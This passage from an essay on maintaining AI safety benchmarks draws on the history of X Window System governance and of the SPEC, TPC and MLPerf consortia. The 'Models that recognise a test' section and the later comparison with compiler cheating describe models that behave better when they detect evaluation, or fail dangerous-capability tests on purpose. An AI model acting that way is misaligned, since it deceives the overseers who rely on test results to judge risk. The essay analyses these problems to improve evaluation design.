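Saturation can also be good, since it may mean that models have mastered a task. It is less welcome in a test for dangerous abilities, because the developer can no longer tell from the results how much more dangerous each new model is than the last.

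#### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had contamination as well as faulty items. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 problems from an earlier test, three per problem, and keeping 500. Developers widely reported their scores on it, and OpenAI used it to track models under its Preparedness Framework. On 23 February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to stop too.

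OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, mostly because the automatic tests required details that the problem never mentioned or checked for features that it did not request. These 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the full 500. If no model could fairly pass them, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

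GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For at least some of them, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem, so this material must have been in their training data.

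OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation because it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks to reach 80.3 per cent. Some of those passes were possible because the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

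No steward oversaw either change. OpenAI recommended one test, withdrew the recommendation, then did the same with a second test, while other organisations made their own decisions. Epoch AI, for instance, has kept its page of results for SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

#### Models that recognise a test

GPT-5.2's reasoning about the "edit_only" task also included "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had recognised that it was taking a test. This does little harm in a coding exercise, where the model has the same goal either way, but it matters much more when the test measures how a model behaves, because the model may behave better if it expects somebody to check.

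Suppose a model leaks confidential data in 10 per cent of real situations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test items, its measured leak rate will be 2 per cent. A later model that is no safer but recognises 95 per cent of the items will score 0.5 per cent. Results can therefore improve each year without the models becoming safer, even if the test items stay secret. In a test for dangerous abilities, a model that recognised the test could also fail on purpose. Replacing the items helps only if the new ones look more like ordinary use.

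### Who maintains a safety test

A benchmark's developers are usually best placed to repair or retire it, but they may have little reason to do so. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks on subjects including mental health, bias and toxic language. They recruited the five through professional contacts and social media, and spoke to each by video for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the interviewees worked in industry at the time and one at a university.

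The interviewers asked how participants kept a benchmark in line with what it was supposed to measure, since ideas of harm change. They deliberately left out contamination, but participants raised it anyway, along with saturation, because they met these problems more often. One said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone.

Only that participant updated his benchmark regularly. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published and treated updates as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the time and money involved and the lack of reward. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anybody was using it, and another would have needed new data that was hard to get. The participants in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own companies' safety decisions. They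 relied on internal tests, user logs and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which they could adapt continually.

Five people from the researchers' own circles cannot represent the field, and none of them specialised in biological weapons or cyberattacks. But a steward could remove their reasons for neglecting maintenance by paying for the work and telling developers who uses their tests. Li and colleagues also point out that the field has no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark, whereas software libraries have version numbers and end-of-support notices. A consortium could supply such rules even if it wrote no tests.

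### What can stay fixed

The four layers of an evaluation become outdated at different rates. In the cyberattack test described at the beginning, the simulated networks might need replacing every year, while the report format could last as long as an X protocol.

| Layer | Could stay fixed for years | Needs scheduled review or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and threshold | The description of the harm | The score that counts as crossing the threshold |
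| Test items | The format of an item and the rules for checking it | The items themselves |
| Procedure | Rules for counting attempts and failed runs | Tools, prompts and token budgets |
| Report | The log format and the required fields | Very little; new fields can be optional |

A log format is the closest counterpart to the X protocol. For each attempt, the harness could record the model version, the item's number, every message and tool call, the tokens used, any error and the score. If labs later needed to record something new, the steward could add an optional field. Older log readers would skip it, just as an X server can find the end of a request without understanding its contents. Researchers could then reanalyse a 2027 log in 2035, even if the test itself was no longer useful.

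Thresholds are harder to keep fixed, because the number depends on the items. A model that scores 50 per cent on an old test may do much worse on a harder replacement without being any less dangerous. The steward could connect the two tests by running the same models on both. Ho and colleagues' method, with its capability C and difficulty D, shows how this might work. Suppose that a model's expected score is

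1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

with a slope a of 0.5 for both tests. If the old test has a difficulty of 10, a model with a capability of 10 scores 50 per cent. On a new test with a difficulty of 12, the same model would score about 27 per cent. A developer whose threshold was 50 per cent on the old test should therefore move it to 27 per cent on the new one. The steward would have to make this comparison before the old items leaked. Otherwise, weaker models would score 50 per cent on the old test, and the new threshold would come out lower than the developer intended.

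Some thresholds would also need review for reasons unrelated to the items. For example, better network defences might make a given level of skill at cyberattacks less dangerous. A steward could set a date for that review even if it left the decision to each developer.

### Whether consensus can keep up

PEX is a discouraging precedent for the pace of review. The companies behind it took six months to write and review the first specification, which is most of the time it took for scores on SWE-Bench Pro to rise from 23 to 80 per cent. If a new test had to wait as long as PEXlib did, the labs would release several generations of models before adopting it.

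Much of PEX's delay, however, came from building the proof of concept, and a test needs a much smaller one. The steward could try new items on existing models as soon as a harness could run them. This would also expose mistakes that reviewers had missed. Three engineers had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI found many of the faults only when it examined the problems that a strong model kept failing. X11's designers similarly missed its lumpy curves until somebody wrote the tests.

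Formal review also depends on people taking part. While the consortium maintained its own X standard, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) was preparing an official version, which had been through two public reviews by October 1992. Scheifler (1992), in *Status of the XWindows dpANS*, reported that about three people had written the response to the comments and only one, Tom Porcher of DEC, had come to the committee's meeting to deal with them. The consortium's members decided the ANSI work was no longer worth the effort and recommended dropping it. Scheifler proposed adding ANSI's improvements to the consortium's own standard.

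An AI consortium could avoid much of this by using consensus only for the parts that last. Members would agree on the log format, the rules for counting attempts and the conditions for replacing a test. They might agree to replace a test when the steward can no longer distinguish the five best models, or when a model can recite the answers. Once a condition was met, the steward's staff would replace items without a vote on each new set. Scheifler had comparable authority over the design of X. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers decide, when they first design a benchmark, how they will revise or retire it. Fixing the conditions in advance would make it harder for a lab to argue for keeping or replacing a test based on how its own models score.

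The staff would still need many expert reviewers. Checking the original 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified took at least 5,097 reviews, and the later audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more. AI agents can do some of this work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents working with a researcher who made the final judgement identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. But the agents ran on OpenAI's Codex, and a consortium that used a member's model to check secret items would have to show those items to that member's system.

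## Open code, confidential tests and the right to fork

The right to fork protected users of X, but an evaluation body that hides its test items cannot offer the same safeguard. MIT published all its code for X11, so anyone who disliked the steward's decisions could copy the code and develop it independently. A fork helped to reverse one of the steward's decisions in 1998, and another replaced the steward in 2004. An evaluation body can publish some parts of an evaluation just as openly, but often has to keep the test items confidential.

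### Free code with few conditions

MIT charged some outside groups for version 6 of X. It dropped the fees in February 1986, with a release of version 10, in the hope that wider use would bring more applications. The new terms, which became known as the *MIT licence*, let anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence with it. The X Consortium's version also barred people from using the consortium's name in advertising without permission.

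Before X, almost every workstation vendor had its own window system, according to FOSSlife's *How the X Window System Influenced Modern Computing*. Once MIT's code was freely available, building a separate system took much more work than adopting X. Suppose that writing a window system takes 20 engineer-years and moving MIT's code to a new machine takes three. A vendor that still wanted its own design would need another 17 engineer-years, and would also have to persuade other companies to write programs for it. Starting from the same code also prevented accidental differences, because every vendor inherited MIT's interpretation of the specification.

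The licence let vendors keep their improvements to themselves. According to Packard, DEC wrote proprietary drawing code for its machines while MIT developed an open counterpart, so two teams did much the same work. In the 2009 talk that Corbet reported, Packard said that vendors never sent any patches back to the free version, though SGCS, a small firm, did give MIT a server for ordinary PCs, which shipped with Release 5 in 1991. SGCS sold its later versions under a closed licence.

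Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement, wanted X to use a *copyleft* licence such as his GNU General Public License (GPL). Copyleft lets anyone change and sell a program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must offer it on the same terms. In *The X Window System Trap*, Stallman accuses the consortium of measuring success by how many computer companies used X. The consortium would not even include other people's copyleft programs in its distribution. Packard eventually decided Stallman had been right.

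X probably would not have become the common standard under copyleft. The companies funding X sold closed software, and several had their own window systems they could have used instead. Stallman himself advises programmers not to copyleft their changes to the core of X, because a fork would do more harm than the copyleft would do good.

### The fee of 1998

The Open Group, which took over X after the consortium closed, tried to charge for it. In early 1998 it announced that companies would have to pay a fee if they made money from distributing the new release, X11R6.4, or any code derived from it. Non-commercial use and the written standards would stay free.

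*X11 non open-source?* (Yoder, 1998) includes an email in which David Knorr, the manager responsible for X at The Open Group, defended the fee. Knorr wrote that quite a few companies profited from technology that The Open Group spent money to produce. The engineers who supported X needed salaries ("There are no volunteers here," he wrote), and he thought the alternative to the fee was to shut down central support.

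Chatfield (1998), in *X statement*, was blunter. He estimated that new features and test suites for X would cost several million dollars. XFree86, the group that gave away a version of X for PCs, had belonged to the consortium at the $5,000 level, and other members had paid that fee for it. Chatfield put its contribution in specifications, protocols and cash at "a flat zero". His company, Xi Graphics, sold X servers that competed with XFree86's free one, and he didn't count the servers XFree86 had written, which were what its users needed. But he had identified a real problem, because the workstation makers had paid for X in order to sell workstations and lost interest once they thought Microsoft had won the desktop.

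XFree86 refused the new terms within about a week. The project's *XFree86 announces position statement about X11R6.4 licensing* (1998) said that XFree86 would continue from X11R6.3, the last free release, and write its own versions of later features where appropriate. It also asked people who sent bug fixes to The Open Group to send them to XFree86 as well. Linus Torvalds, the OpenBSD operating system project and Metro Link, a company that sold X software, supported the fork. Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, announced that it would not ship anything derived from X11R6.4.

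The Open Group had no legal way to stop them. Alan Cox (1998), a Linux developer, pointed out on the kernel mailing list that the group could not change the licence of code it had already released. He also thought XFree86 already controlled X in practice.

The Open Group restored the old licence that September. On the 18th, Perry Metzger (1998) told a mailing list for the NetBSD operating system that the change might come that day, but that X11R6.4 was already dead and "XFree does all the development now." Debian welcomed the decision six days later in Robinson's *Debian applauds Open Groups decision to re-free X source* (1998). The fork then ended because XFree86 decided to base its next major version on X11R6.4, according to its release notes for version 3.3.6.

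The prospect of a permanent split probably helped to change The Open Group's mind. But by then it had also closed its own X project, so it no longer had X engineers for the fees to support. X.Org chose Metro Link to maintain the official code, according to Murphy, and paid for the work with membership dues. A consortium that gives away a harness will also need income from something other than selling the code.

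### How XFree86 lost X

XFree86 started in 1992, when four programmers began fixing bugs in the PC server that SGCS had given to MIT. As Linux spread, XFree86 became the de facto steward of X, and some of its developers grew dissatisfied. Keith Packard, a member of its core team, complained of slow releases, too few developers and poor cooperation with other projects. In March 2003 the team expelled him for privately seeking support for a fork.

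*Weekly Edition for March 27, 2003* (Brockmeier, 2003) describes both sides of the quarrel. Packard wanted the wider community to govern XFree86. David Wexelblat, one of its founders, preferred a system in which people gained influence by doing good work. He blamed the companies that relied on XFree86 for paying plenty of people to work on Linux and databases but very few to work on X. XFree86 invited public discussion and received more than 700 messages in eight days.

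The right to fork was of little use at first. OSNews' *x marks the spot looking back at x11 developments of past year* describes Xouvert, a fork that began in August 2003 and made slow progress. The developers of Cygwin/X, which ran X on Microsoft Windows, left XFree86 that October because they could not get their changes into the main code. XFree86's core team disbanded in December, but most free operating systems still shipped XFree86.

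On 29 January 2004, David Dawes, the president of XFree86, announced a new licence that required anyone distributing the software to acknowledge XFree86 in the documentation or in the software itself, in the same place and form as other such acknowledgements. The GPL, which covered much of the other software on a Linux system, forbids distributors to add restrictions of this kind, so developers feared that they could no longer legally combine GPL programs with XFree86's libraries. According to Proffitt's *XFree86 License Causes Distros to Rethink Plans*, Mandrake, Red Hat, Debian, Gentoo and OpenBSD all rejected the new version because of the licence.

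Dawes replied that many of these distributors had shipped software with similar or more onerous licences for years, according to Internet News' *With Release, X.Org Seals Fate of XFree86* (2004). Debian's leader, Martin Michlmayr, told the same outlet that XFree86 had been unwilling to change how it worked and that the licence was only the last straw. Jim Gettys complained that developers had no way to appeal against XFree86's decisions.

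The new X.Org Foundation released its own version, X11R6.7, on 6 April 2004, less than ten weeks after Dawes's announcement. It combined the official X.Org code with an XFree86 4.4 release candidate that still had the old licence (Shiman, 2004, *X.Org Foundation releases X Window System X11R6.7*). Red Hat, SUSE and Debian endorsed the release, and Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun sponsored the foundation. Membership was free for anyone who took part in the work. XFree86 issued its last release in 2008.

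Xouvert and X.Org had the same legal right to copy XFree86, but X.Org also had experienced developers, the official name and the support of a few large distributors, who chose the X server for most Linux users. Switching was easy for the distributors because both versions followed the X protocol, so existing programs kept working. XFree86 still owned its name and code, but it lost its authority because the people who had recognised it took a copy of the code and recognised X.Org instead.

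A steward that knows its code can be forked has a reason to listen to its users. The threat of a fork is weaker when nobody else can do the work, and it did not bring in the money that Wexelblat and Knorr both said X needed.

### Wayland and XLibre

Forking the code could not fix problems in the X protocol itself. Under X, any program on the screen can normally record what the user types into other programs, including passwords. Modern programs also tend to draw their own windows, which a separate program called a compositor combines into the final picture. The X server does little more than pass data between the programs and the compositor. In 2008 Kristian Høgsberg, an X developer, started *Wayland*, a new protocol in which programs hand their finished windows directly to the compositor.

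Wayland uses a different protocol from X, so it is a replacement rather than a fork. To keep old programs working, its developers added Xwayland, an X server that runs inside a Wayland system. Many of Wayland's developers came from X.Org, so the people responsible for X were also moving its users away from it. In *on abandoning the X server* (2020), the X server's longtime maintainer wrote that "X works extremely well for what it is" but was deeply flawed. *PeppermintOS Is Moving From Xorg to XLibre to Avoid Wayland* (Prakash, 2026) reports that most Linux distributions have now switched to Wayland.

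Enrico Weigelt, who made more changes to the X.Org server in 2024 than anyone else, wanted to keep developing X, so he forked the server in mid-2025 to create XLibre. At around the same time, freedesktop.org, which hosts X.Org's code, banned him from its development site. *Xlibre 25.0 summer solstice release* (Weigelt, 2025) announced a large clean-up of the code and an extension that keeps groups of programs apart so that they can't harm each other. This addresses one of the main complaints about X without giving up the protocol.

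XLibre had more than 50 contributors and had made 30 releases by its first anniversary in June 2026, according to *XLibre Marks Its First Anniversary With Stable 25.1 Xserver Release* (Borisov, 2026). The project listed 11 distributions that used it as their default X server. One of these, Artix Linux, had adopted XLibre in April but returned to the X.Org server in August after an unusually large number of bug reports, and then stopped packaging XLibre. Prakash reports that a veteran Artix developer resigned after people harassed him over the decision. In September PeppermintOS, a lightweight distribution, said it would move to XLibre.

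X.Org still maintains the X server. A Russian Linux site reported a release candidate for version 26.1 in *Выходит X.Org Server 26.1 RC1 с новыми фичами* (2026). In November, X.Org fixed eight security flaws, including one that a malicious monitor could exploit, a month after fixing twelve others (Pogorelec, 2026, *X.Org patches eight server vulnerabilities a month after fixing 12 others*). XLibre's anniversary release also included fixes for flaws in the X.Org server. The fork therefore still benefits from X.Org's work, but it gives people who want to stay with X an alternative if X.Org ever stops.

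XLibre does little harm to people who ignore it, since the same programs run on XLibre and on the X.Org server it was forked from. A minority fork of an AI evaluation would be more disruptive, because it would leave the other labs with fewer results to compare.

### Inspect, an open harness

Inspect, an MIT-licensed harness that AISI released in May 2024, is the closest counterpart in AI testing to X's sample implementation.

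An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the test items, usually with the correct answers. A solver gives each item to the model, and can also give it tools and let it work through many steps. A scorer grades the result. A tester can replace one part and keep the others, for example by running the same items and scorer with a different solver. Inspect can run the model's commands inside an isolated container, and it keeps a log of the messages, tool calls and scores.

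Inspect saves labs money in the same way MIT's code did. A lab that adopts it does not have to write its own software for connecting models, isolating them and keeping records. METR has moved its testing to Inspect. AISI belongs to the British government, which could cut its budget or change its purpose, but the licence would let METR and other users keep using and developing the code.

Private changes matter more for an evaluation harness than they did for X. When DEC wrote faster drawing code, the code still drew the same shapes. If a lab changes its harness to give the model another try after each mistake, the score can go up, and the MIT licence allows the lab to keep that change secret.

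Copyleft would not solve this problem. The GPL requires people to share their changes only when they distribute the program, and a lab can run a modified harness on its own computers without distributing it. A steward could instead control the name of the test. Anyone could alter the harness, but a lab could call its result official only if it used the standard version or published its changes. Chatfield noted in 1998 that the steward of X might similarly be able to make XFree86 stop using the name "X Window System" until its software met the specifications.

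### Why test items are harder to publish

If a steward publishes its test items, they can end up in models' training data and become useless as tests. Some items are also dangerous. A good question about how to make a virus more infectious, along with its answer, could help someone do it, and a set of realistic computer break-ins with worked solutions could help a criminal.

One way around this is to test less dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test from 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its developers removed the most sensitive material and asked about knowledge related to dangerous work. Anyone can check the questions, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with an attack. This approach also doesn't prevent contamination.

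#### AILuminate's two sets of prompts

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that also runs widely used speed tests for AI hardware, instead divides its test prompts into a practice set and a hidden set. Its AILuminate test measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and weapons that can kill large numbers of people. Half are practice prompts, which developers can use while they improve a model, and MLCommons has published a sample of 1,200 of these online. It keeps the other half hidden and uses them for official results.

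A group of AI models decides whether each answer breaks AILuminate's rules. MLCommons then compares the share of bad answers with that of a reference system, which it built from openly available models. Suppose that the reference system gives a bad answer to 4 per cent of the prompts. The grades would then be:

| Grade | Rule | Share of bad answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
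| Very good | Less than half the reference share | 0.1% to 2% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference share | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference share | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference share | More than 12% |

The hidden prompts make it harder to get a good grade by memorising the test. For example, a lab whose model gives bad answers to 7 per cent of prompts might train it on the practice prompts until it gives bad answers to only 1 per cent of them, which would earn "very good". If the model has mostly learned those particular prompts, it might still give bad answers to 5 per cent of the hidden ones, which would earn only "good". With 12,000 hidden prompts, the margin of error on that 5 per cent is about 0.4 percentage points, so chance could not explain the gap. Mistakes by the AI graders could cause a larger error than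 sampling does.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a tester has to send its hidden prompts there, and the developer could record them. A contract can forbid this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer had complied. The risk is smaller for open models, because the tester can run them on its own machines.

AILuminate's method also works better for some dangers than for others. A practice prompt that asks for help with a crime contains little dangerous information, because the harmful details would be in the answer. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen needs detailed tasks and a way to recognise correct solutions. Even its practice set might be too dangerous to publish, in which case the steward could release only simpler examples in the same format.

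### What outsiders can do

Gettys and the other dissatisfied developers did not need XFree86's permission to copy its code. A steward that neglects a secret test is harder to replace, because critics can copy the harness but would have to write new items, and they could not compare their results directly with years of results from the old ones.

Outsiders can still check some of the steward's work. If the steward publishes a detailed description of what the items cover, another group can write its own items from that description, much as a programmer could build an X server from the protocol document alone. Suppose a model's official score is 65 per cent and an outside group writes 200 new items. If both sets are equally difficult, the model should score within about 7 percentage points of 65 per cent on the new items, plus a small allowance for error in the official score. A score of 45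 per cent would suggest contamination, a difference in difficulty or a fault in one of the tests. Running several models on both sets would help to distinguish these causes, because a difference in difficulty should affect all the models.

The steward can publish old test items when it replaces them. Outsiders could then look for wrong answers and unfair questions, as OpenAI's engineers did for SWE-bench Verified. Their findings would come too late to correct decisions that labs had already made, but users would learn whether to trust the steward with the next set.

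The steward can use a *cryptographic hash* to prove that it has not altered the old items before publishing them. This calculation turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The steward publishes the string before the first test and the file several years later. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the steward has changed even one letter, the strings will almost certainly differ. The string reveals practically nothing about the questions as long as the steward adds random text to the file, which prevents people from checking guesses. Items that remain dangerous would have to stay secret after they retire, so only approved reviewers, such as independent auditors, could make the check.

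None of this lets users take the test and run it elsewhere. A consortium could come closer to allowing that by depositing a full copy of the items and past logs with a second institution. Its rules could require that institution to hand them to a new steward if, for instance, two-thirds of the members voted for one. But in a consortium of three labs, two could remove a steward for being too strict, so the rules would need to give governments or other outsiders a say.

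Outsiders can also stop accepting the results. Linux distributors decided the fate of XFree86 because they chose which X server their users received. Governments and large customers have similar influence over an AI test, since a lab gains little from a good score that its customers and regulators ignore. They can use this influence only if another test is available.

### One test or several

Much of the case for a single test is practical. Readers can compare every lab's results, and labs pay for only one set of runs. Few people can write a realistic test for biological weapons, and two teams would compete for them. Each additional test would also create another set of dangerous items that someone could steal.

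A single test also has only one set of blind spots. Every lab will learn to do well on it, and some will train their models on similar tasks. If its items leak, nobody has a reliable result until the steward writes new ones. The steward can become lazy or too friendly to the labs without losing its users.

Whether a second test improves safety depends on how labs are allowed to use it. Suppose two tests each pass 20 per cent of dangerous models and fail 5 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

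| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 5% |
| A model must pass both tests | 4% | about 10% |
| A model must pass either test | 36% | about 0.3% |

Depending on the reporting rules, the same two tests can cut the number of dangerous models that get through to a fifth, or nearly double it. The number nearly doubles when a lab may take both tests and report only the better result, as the last row shows. This is a version of the problem Lerner and Tirole described, in which a company looks for a sympathetic certifier. Rival tests are therefore a safeguard only if labs have to take all of them and publish every result.

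The 4 per cent figure is also optimistic. If both tests rely on the same published research or the same experts, they will tend to miss the same dangers. In the worst case, they would pass exactly the same dangerous models, and the second test would add cost without catching any more.

X had one protocol and, at times, several competing servers. The closest equivalent for AI would be one harness and one log format, with two or three sets of secret test items from different organisations. Labs would save money by running all the tests with the same software, and readers could compare models on each test. If one organisation's items leaked or its standards slipped, governments and customers could rely on the other organisations' tests until it recovered or somebody replaced it.

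The extra tests would cost most in fields such as biology, where experts are scarce and the test items are dangerous. But a second test is also most justified in these fields, because missing a dangerous model there could do the most harm. Teams with different expertise should write the two tests separately, even if that means paying two small teams instead of one large one.

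## How results are checked and rules enforced

The X Consortium had little need to police its members, because a vendor that broke the X protocol annoyed its own customers. If a DEC server had misread a standard request, a program running on a Sun workstation would have drawn the wrong picture on the DEC screen, and somebody would have complained. But when a lab runs a safety test badly, nobody notices unless another tester repeats the test or the model causes harm.

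### Conformance tests and the X name

Vendors wanted to find faults before their customers did. The consortium had a test suite that checked an X system against the written specifications, one statement at a time. At first, some statements were impossible to test because software could not press keys or move a mouse. MIT then produced an extension called XTEST, which lets a program imitate a user's input.

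A larger suite, VSW5, included all the consortium's tests and covered 1,000 interfaces, according to ApTest's *X11R5 Test Suite*. The Open Group used it to certify products. Its *X Window System Display* sets out the requirements for servers, and its *X Window System Application Interface* sets out those for the libraries that programs call. Both pair the specifications with a vendor questionnaire and the VSW5 tests. In 2005 the suite's owners gave it to the X.Org Foundation, which made it open source, as the foundation announced in *X Window System Test Suite Contributed by ApTest and The Open Group* (2005).

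MIT also had some leverage through its trademark on "X Window System". But a vendor could still sell a server that failed every conformance test, because the code's licence did not require passing them.

An AI consortium could test harnesses in much the same way. It could write a dummy model whose answers it knows and have each lab run it. Suppose the dummy solves 13 of 40 items on its first attempt and another 7 on its second. A correct harness will report 32.5 per cent for one attempt and 50 per cent for two. If a lab's harness reports 50 per cent for one attempt, it is miscounting. This test would catch honest mistakes with little effort, but a dishonest lab could pass it with the standard harness and use a different one for its real model.

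### SPEC and the Transaction Processing Performance Council

Computer makers had a more similar problem when they advertised the speed of their machines, because buyers could not easily tell whether a published figure was fair. In 1988 they founded two consortia to address it. Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun started what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), and three of those four were also founding members of the X Consortium. Another group of vendors started the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which measures how fast a database system handles business transactions and how much that speed costs.

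SPEC's best-known tests, the CPU suites, measure how long a computer takes to run a set of real programs. SPEC supplies the source code, and the tester uses a *compiler* to turn it into instructions for a particular processor. Under the run rules for CPU 2026, the latest version, testers can't change the source code except in a few narrow circumstances, and they must disclose everything that affects performance. They run each program three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower time. Customers must be able to obtain the same hardware and software and get about the same result.

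The rules also cover tuning, which resembles elicitation in AI testing. Every tester must report a "base" score, using one set of compiler settings for all the programs in a suite. The tester can add a "peak" score, with settings chosen separately for each program. Readers can therefore compare machines under similar conditions and also see how well each one performs with expert tuning.

Under its rules, SPEC assumes that the tester is honest. It does not use independent auditors for these tests, and a company can publish a result without sending it to SPEC for review. But any SPEC member can demand the raw files, which the company must supply within ten working days. In an example from the rules, a company claims a score of 1,000. A competitor gets the files, finds that the machine had 50 chips, and is free to advertise that its own machine scored 999 with only 25.

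These obligations come with the licence for the tests, so they also bind companies that are not members. The MIT licence imposed no comparable obligations on vendors. An AI consortium could combine the two approaches by giving away its harness and licensing its secret test items only to labs that agree to report every result.

A company that wants to publish a TPC result hires a TPC-certified auditor, who checks the test before publication. The company must also publish a full disclosure report that gives the price of the whole system and enough detail for others to repeat the test. Competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result, and the TPC can withdraw it if a challenge succeeds.

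Even this system did not, in its early years, forbid database features added mainly to raise TPC scores. In 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding one. Oracle replied, fairly, that it had followed the rules as written, and the TPC then banned such features. The TPC's penalties have been small. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising, before publishing a result, that a forthcoming system was faster than IBM's.

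Both bodies mainly guard against scores that are too high, since every vendor wants to look fast. In a test for dangerous abilities, a lab usually benefits from a low score, so some of the rules would have to be reversed. If a lab ran such a test twice, it should report the higher score. It should also have to report its peak score, because an attacker will not keep to the standard settings.

### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

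In early 2024, SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published results for its CPU 2017 suites, most of them for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) was an early report, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives the higher count. The testers had used versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler, which sped up one of the test programs, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. The optimization had little use outside the test, and SPEC ruled that it used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset."

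Three results for servers with the same pair of Intel processors show the effect. The results from Supermicro (SPEC, 2022) and xFusion (SPEC, 2023) carry warnings. ASUS used a later compiler, and its result has no warning (SPEC, 2023).

| Server maker | Compiler version | xalancbmk score | Overall base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (flagged) | 2022.1 | 1,680 | 981 |
| xFusion (flagged) | 2023.0 | 1,800 | 997 |
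| ASUS (not flagged) | 2023.2.3 | 1,400 | 1,010 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for ten programs, which is the tenth root of their product. If xFusion's xalancbmk score had been 1,400 and nothing else had changed, its overall score would have been

997 × (1,400 / 1,800)^(1/10) ≈ 972

or about 2.5 per cent lower. This is only an estimate, because the servers differed in other ways. The ASUS machine had the highest overall score despite its low xalancbmk score, mostly because another program ran 21 per cent faster than on xFusion's. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would not have noticed anything odd.

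TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the trick raised overall scores by about 4 per cent on this kind of test and 9 per cent on the test of how quickly a machine finishes a single task. Because the overall score averages ten programs, a 9 per cent rise means xalancbmk ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4).

SPEC said it would stop publishing results that used the trick, but it kept the old ones in its database for historical reference. Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision. The warnings appeared on the results of server makers such as Supermicro, although Intel had written the compiler.

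SPEC reissued Supermicro's result with the warning more than a year after the original was published. By then, according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, Intel had removed the trick from its compiler and launched its next generation of processors. A similar delay in AI would leave a misleading safety result in place for several generations of models.

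SPEC's correction was thorough because every report listed the compiler version, which let SPEC find the affected results without repeating any tests. If AI labs recorded the harness version in every log, a steward that found a fault in the harness could flag all the affected scores the same day.

Under SPEC's current rules, a tuning method counts as a "benchmark special" if it recognises a SPEC program by its name or some other signature, or if the compiler contains parts of the program. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independent, widely used program by more than 1.75 per cent. The comparison is between the median of ten runs with the method and the median of ten without. If these tests conflict or neither settles the matter, SPEC uses its judgement.

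AI testing has counterparts to both kinds of cheating. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is like the compiler that recognises a SPEC program, and a model whose training data included test material, known as contamination, is like the compiler that contains parts of a SPEC program. A steward could also borrow the defence. A lab that trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, could show that the model also refuses new requests that independent testers have written in a different style. But this evidence is harder to judge than a compiler's, because nobody can switch off one part of a model's training and rerun the test.

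### MLPerf and review by competitors

MLPerf, which MLCommons runs alongside AILuminate, lets competitors object to results before they become public. It measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies submit their results and code by a common deadline, then spend several weeks inspecting each other's submissions. A committee that includes the submitters decides any objections. In the "closed" division, everyone has to run an equivalent model to the same standard of accuracy, so that the main differences are in hardware and software. An "open" division allows more freedom, and its results are listed separately.

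MLPerf's rules forbid a system from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently, or from storing answers for reuse. MLPerf has checked for stored answers by sending a system the same query repeatedly. If the system becomes much faster, it is probably reusing an old answer. Some submissions also get a closer audit, and part of the selection is random, so a company cannot be sure of avoiding an audit.

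Review before publication would suit AI labs better than SPEC's slower process, because reviewers could catch a mistake before a model's release. However, while Nvidia can show competitors the code for a speed test without much harm, the logs of a biological weapons test may contain dangerous instructions, and the results may reveal a lot about an unreleased model, so a small group of reviewers from outside the labs would have to read the most sensitive logs.

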